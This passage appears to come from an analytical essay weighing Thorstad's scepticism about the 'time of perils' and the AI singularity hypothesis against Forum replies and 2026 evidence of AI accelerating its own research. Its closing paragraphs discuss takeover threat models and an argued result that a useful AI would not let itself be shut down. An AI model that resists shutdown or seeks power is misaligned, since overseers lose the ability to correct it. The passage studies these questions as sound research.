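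A gain of 1.05v is slightly more than the value of the whole present century, which is large for one percentage point but not astronomical. At a probability of one in a million, the hypothesis would add only 0.0001v, but if value also grew quadratically, it would add about 20,000v. Thorstad agreed in a comment on his 2022 post that a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis, with a very short perilous period and very low risk afterwards, gives astronomical value on many assumptions.

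He also argued that risk might fall and then rise again from time to time, since today's dangerous technologies and reckless leaders won't be the last. In the illustration, if risk returned to 20% once every hundred centuries, surviving this century would secure about 480 centuries instead of 10,000, and the one-point cut would be worth about 5v.

Thorstad also thought that without a positive argument, the hypothesis might deserve a probability below one in a million, or even one in a billion, because few quantities in nature stay moderate, rise sharply, and then fall almost to nothing forever. One reader objected that most of the surprise is in the sharp rise, which the pessimist already accepts. After that, a return to normal is not obviously stranger than a risk that stays high. Another reader pointed out that risk could also oscillate or drift, and the first reader then conceded that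 such considerations might lower the probability to between 10% and 0.1%. That range seems more reasonable than one in a billion, given how little anyone knows about long-run existential risk.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on Kruus's summary, thought that risk per century was the wrong unit for some dangers. He compared two ways of falling off a boat. A sailor may slip at any time (a *state risk*) or fall in while putting up the sail, which happens only once (a *transition risk*). Suppose humanity faces one transition that carries a 50% risk, and we don't know when it will happen. On Cotton-Barratt's assumptions about the timing, the risk is about 16% in the next century and only 0.01% in a century 10,000 years from now. No obvious date marks the end of the danger, but humanity has a 50% chance of surviving indefinitely.

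Titotal answered that nuclear weapons have become a permanent danger, and saw no reason why later technologies would be different. Cotton-Barratt agreed about nuclear weapons but thought most of the risk from AI comes from the transition. He also agreed with Thorstad that a very large future requires a very low risk, but they disagreed about whether we need to be likely to reach that low risk or only to have some chance of reaching it. Transition risks help Cotton-Barratt's case only if there are few of them, since ten transitions with a 20% risk each would leave an 11% chance of survival, the same as ten centuries with a 20% risk each.

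Rendall used the same distinction a week after his post on space, in *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024). He added that superintelligent AI may be impossible, and that whether it is possible is a single question with a fixed answer, not a danger that we face afresh every century. He also argued from uncertainty about the rate of extinction. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used a risk of 0.1% per year, which implies less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this rate was at least ten times too high. At a tenth of the rate, the chance of surviving that long is 37%. Someone who finds both rates equally plausible should put the chance at about 18%, nearly all of which comes from the lower rate.

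That kind of uncertainty makes the expected future longer, but it doesn't by itself make a proportional cut in this century's risk more valuable, because in the simple model such a cut is worth the same at every rate of risk. The cut is worth more only if risk is high now and low later in the same possible world. Rendall's estimate of a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure our long-term survival therefore helps his case more. If that security arrived after this century, the one-point cut in the illustration would be worth about 5v or 10v. When a reader asked why he had chosen 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, Rendall said it was a subjective judgement.

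Bentham's Bulldog assumes two 10% chances, which multiply to 1%. That gives only about 1v in the illustration, so his case depends on his enormous figure for future lives. He also argues that humanity might not need lasting safety, because a spacefaring civilization that destroyed itself after 10,000 years could first create huge numbers of happy digital minds. This avoids the need for near-zero risk, but it requires value to grow extremely quickly. Arepo objected that in ordinary life the expected payoff often falls as the promised reward gets larger, and saw no reason for astronomical rewards to be an exception.

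Thorstad's broader answer is to keep "shedding zeros" from the estimated value of longtermist work. In the 2022 comments, he imagined someone who thinks this work is 10^15 times better than the alternatives. If they give the time of perils a probability of one in 100,000, the advantage falls to 10^10, and doubts about their moral theory or about whether the future will be good reduce it further. He admitted that longtermist work might still be better. The reductions also can't overlap. For example, his factor of 2,000 for background risk in the biosecurity estimate assumes that risk stays at 20%, so anyone who has already discounted for the chance that there is no time of perils can't apply that factor as well.

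Mhendric, replying to Bentham's Bulldog, accepted that the small-probability argument might work but thought it changed what longtermists ask people to believe. The original case needed only a dangerous technology and many future people. The new case also needs a technology that could remove nearly all other risks if we used it well, which makes it much less attractive to anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is coming.

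## Whether AI could rapidly make itself far more intelligent

Many people who expect AI to end the time of perils assume that it will improve very quickly. The best-known argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe depends on the same assumption. In "Against the singularity hypothesis", Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to believe it.

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who observed in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine better than any human at all such activities could therefore design better machines than we can, including its own successor. In Thorstad's version of the hypothesis, the general intelligence of self-improving AI would grow at an accelerating rate until there was a fundamental break in human history. By then, machines would be orders of magnitude more intelligent than we are and would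 control our future. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Harris adds that the change would take years or months at most.

Exponential growth is usually too slow for AI to rapidly make itself far more intelligent. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and intelligence becomes infinite on a definite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad warns that growth of this kind tends to level off. A famous 1960 model predicted an infinite world population by 2026, but the projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion in 2100.

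### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad gives five reasons to be sceptical of such growth. Harris puts four under headings. The fifth, which he mentions in his introduction, is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By an extraordinary claim Thorstad means one that is improbable before considering the evidence, and he thinks sustained hyperbolic growth qualifies. This sets the standard of proof, but Thorstad needs the other four reasons to show why growth would slow.

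One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that discoveries get harder. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first, leaving those that are deeper and shrewder. Hardware capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a pattern known as Moore's law, but by the end of that period it took about eighteen times as much research effort to keep up the pace. AI might do research faster than we do, but it would face the same growing difficulty.

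Bottlenecks can also hold back progress. If nine tenths of a program's running time is eliminated, the program runs only ten times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. Thorstad expects something similar for AI, because better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can suddenly start building all of these thousands of times faster. Physical and financial limits are another obstacle. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together makes chips overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

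Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than hardware. Neil Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, and found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent over that period, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible.

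This last argument depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Thorstad invites advocates to suggest better measures, but he doesn't base his case on the difficulty of defining intelligence. In his interview with Into AI Safety, he agreed with Chalmers that we could restate the hypothesis using performance on a large collection of reasoning tests instead of "intelligence".

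### The arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers relies on the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that making a designer more intelligent always improves its ability to design intelligent systems by at least the same proportion. Each generation of AI would then improve on the last by at least as large a proportion as before, and intelligence would explode if the generations came quickly enough. As evidence, Chalmers points out that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important.

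Thorstad objects that Chalmers's example of Turing inventing the computer is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design things, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and didn't invent the computer. Harris writes that Chalmers's thesis would have to be true "at any time", but it only has to hold through enough rounds of self-improvement to make AI far more intelligent than humans.

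Bostrom treats the rate at which AI improves as *optimisation power* divided by *recalcitrance*. Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into AI, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Three are that engineers could quickly streamline the first computer emulation of a human brain, train an AI on a larger library, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but too modest to support an intelligence explosion. The other two are that a single software insight might be enough to cause one, and that a system might improve rapidly once its general reasoning became good enough to work on itself. Thorstad thinks these restate the hypothesis without supporting it.

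Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance falls in proportion to it. He supports the second assumption with Moore's law, and supposes that roughly constant effort has doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months. Thorstad replies that effort was not constant, and that hardware capacity is not intelligence. These objections remove Bostrom's evidence, but they don't show that growth would slow down.

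### The exchange on the Forum

Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research group Epoch AI, commented on Harris's summary that growth can be hyperbolic even with strongly diminishing returns to innovation, citing a 2023 paper in which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu show this. Sevilla, who had read only the summary, thought Thorstad was conflating a sudden takeoff with a slower one that is still hyperbolic. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. They were one of his five reasons for doubt, and he was asking for an argument strong enough to overcome those reasons.

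Sevilla argued that standard models of economic growth predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most economically useful tasks and if we can turn economic output into more AI workers. Thorstad replied that his paper was about the technological singularity, that most economists regard the economic version as a fringe view, and that Sevilla's institute should publish in leading economics journals if it wanted to change their minds. He also distinguished *accelerated* growth, which has moved to a higher rate, from *accelerating* growth, whose rate keeps rising. China's growth of 10% a year in the 2000s was fast but not accelerating. He called it "deeply misleading" to say that accelerating growth had been normal for most of history, because he saw only a few shifts from slower modes of growth to faster ones.

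Matthew Barnett didn't see the distinction between the two singularities, since economists generally think technological innovation is the main cause of long-run growth. Ryan Greenblatt thought that moving from slower to faster modes of growth sounded very much like acceleration. Both objections are reasonable, but Harris gave a better reason for distinguishing the two singularities. He said that even if AI made the economy grow ten times faster, showing that AI could overpower us would take a further argument. He suspected that much of the disagreement was about whether the hypothesis means AI that can do most economically useful work or AI that can overpower all of humanity however we resist.

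Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed an intermediate version in which the economy grows more than tenfold within a decade. That is about 26% a year, which is extremely fast by ordinary standards but compatible with humans staying firmly in control. It is also much weaker than Thorstad's definition, since growth at a steady 26% wouldn't be accelerating. In the 2025 interview, Thorstad complained about people who defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis, without accelerating growth or vastly superhuman machines, and then claim that nobody meant more than that. He also acknowledged that counter-models exist.

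### When growth accelerates

Sevilla's claim is easier to assess with an equation. Let A be the capability of AI systems and E the amount of effective research going into them, and suppose that A grows at a proportional rate of k·E^λ/A^β, where k is a constant. Here β measures how quickly discoveries get harder. Each time A doubles, the same research effort produces growth that is slower by a factor of 2^β. The other exponent, λ, measures how much extra effort helps, so doubling the effort speeds up growth by a factor of 2^λ. If AI does the research and its effort is proportional to its capability, we can replace E with A:

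dA/dt = k·A^(1−β+λ)

Each doubling of A then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is greater than β, the doublings get shorter and growth accelerates without limit unless something outside the model stops it. If β is greater, the doublings get longer. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| Years until capability has grown | 2-fold | 32-fold | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
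|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.8, β = 0.3 | 1 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| λ = β | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| λ = 0.3, β = 0.8 | 1 | 11 | 75 | 2,470 |

Discoveries get harder in the top row too, and extra effort has diminishing returns, but growth still becomes infinite after about three years and five months. So Sevilla is right that diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion. Whether one happens depends on the growth assumptions, as Thorstad argues, and nobody in the thread estimated λ and β for AI research.

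Thorstad's figures for Moore's law don't show that growth would slow. Hardware capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while the effort required rose eighteen-fold, so each doubling needed only about 14% more effort than the last. If each doubling had also increased effective research effort by more than 14%, progress would have accelerated. His point about hardware and intelligence matters more, because doubling the hardware may produce much less than double the useful research. If research ability rises only with the logarithm of hardware, the growing difficulty of discoveries eventually outpaces the gains in research ability, even if each doubling makes the next only slightly harder.

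Bottlenecks also weaken the loop by reducing what extra effort can achieve. One reader, calebp, thought Thorstad had made them sound too rigid. If data runs short, a company can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use more computing power to generate it. Progress in chips and algorithms seems to come from many small improvements rather than from one component that holds up everything else. This is a good reply to the claim that a single bottleneck is enough to weaken the loop, although substitutes can run out as well.

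Another reader, RobertM, thought humans must be close to the least intelligent things that could design something smarter than themselves, and noted that AI was already superhuman in several narrow domains. He asked what evidence would convince Thorstad, "short of us stumbling into the situation under discussion". One answer is evidence that AI is speeding up its own development and that each improvement makes the next come faster.

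### The evidence from 2026

Evidence of the first kind began to appear in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki 2026), gives figures for the company's *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026) analyses the 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

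This bears on two of Thorstad's premises, that discoveries get harder and that performance lags behind hardware. In a footnote he cites *scaling laws*, on which loss falls as a power of inputs such as computing power. Exponential growth in those inputs should then bring smaller and smaller falls in loss. On OpenAI's curve the falls have grown larger instead, but AI research by AI is not the only possible cause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that the test set was small.

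Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it excludes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Because the loss curve didn't reflect most of that progress, a sevenfold change in its slope doesn't mean that capabilities are improving seven times as fast.

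METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers more direct evidence. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

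The singularity hypothesis depends on whether AI's self-improvement compounds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three steps: more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort makes AI more capable. He thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. For the second step, a doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the strongest bottleneck views, but a shortage could still come later. The third step also looks somewhat stronger. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, which he still considers far from inevitable.

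After METR's report, nostalgebraist offered a more sceptical reading on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then progressed at a steady rate, so Anthropic's speed-up may have come from the same improvement in reinforcement learning, only later. Epoch AI found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on several measures, but not on WeirdML V2, a test unlike the tasks that recent reinforcement learning has focused on. In the terms Thorstad used against Sevilla, a single speed-up would be accelerated growth, not accelerating growth. A second speed-up at the same company, without a matching increase in computing power, would be much stronger evidence for the hypothesis.

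OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is relevant to bottlenecks because it measures how much coding agents speed up AI research and where they still perform unevenly. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models, so people still have to do much of the work. If all the tasks took equally long and the successful ones required no human time, automating 46% of them would make the work at most 1.9 times as fast, and automating 25% would make it at most 1.3 times as fast.

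Together, these results make Thorstad's case weaker than it was in 2024. The claim that AI can substantially speed up AI research is no longer extraordinary, and the bottlenecks haven't prevented a first doubling of the pace. His demand for evidence of sustained acceleration is still reasonable, because the hypothesis requires many more doublings.

### AI risk without a singularity

Harris ends his summary by suggesting that doubt about the singularity might naturally lead to doubt that AI is a major existential risk. He limits this to concern that rests on an argument like Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's, in which a single AI project gets so far ahead of the others that it can impose its will on the world. The argument also assumes that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power.

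Thorstad recognises that newer arguments, such as Joseph Carlsmith's, don't depend on a singularity, but he thinks they face three extra problems. First, if AI improves more slowly, rivals have time to catch up and humanity has time to react. Second, if AI is less powerful, someone has to show how abilities such as hacking and social influence could destroy humanity, when even deliberately using every nuclear weapon probably wouldn't come close. Third, if the danger is distant, today's safety research may be useless for the systems that eventually matter. The third problem looks much less serious in late 2026, since AI can arrive soon without improving hyperbolically, but the second remains serious.

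Harris's Future of Life Institute profile lists "Existential risk from artificial intelligence in the absence of a singularity" as work in progress and includes its abstract. No finished version seems to have appeared. In the abstract, Harris argues that the case for AI risk needs only much weaker claims about future systems. If they reach broadly human-level performance, he writes, there are already plausible paths to an existential catastrophe. If he is right, someone could accept everything in Thorstad's paper and still think AI a serious existential risk. However, the abstract doesn't describe the paths, so readers can't tell from it whether they clear Thorstad's second hurdle.

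The other abstract on the profile, "Safe or useful? An impossibility theorem for AI safety", concerns what AI would want. Harris claims that a system that lets us shut it down will sometimes choose *stochastically dominated* options, meaning that some alternative gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of success and a better chance of reaching some. He argues that such a system would not be useful, so a useful system would not let us turn it off. That result would support the worry about power-seeking for any AI intelligent enough to plan around being switched off.
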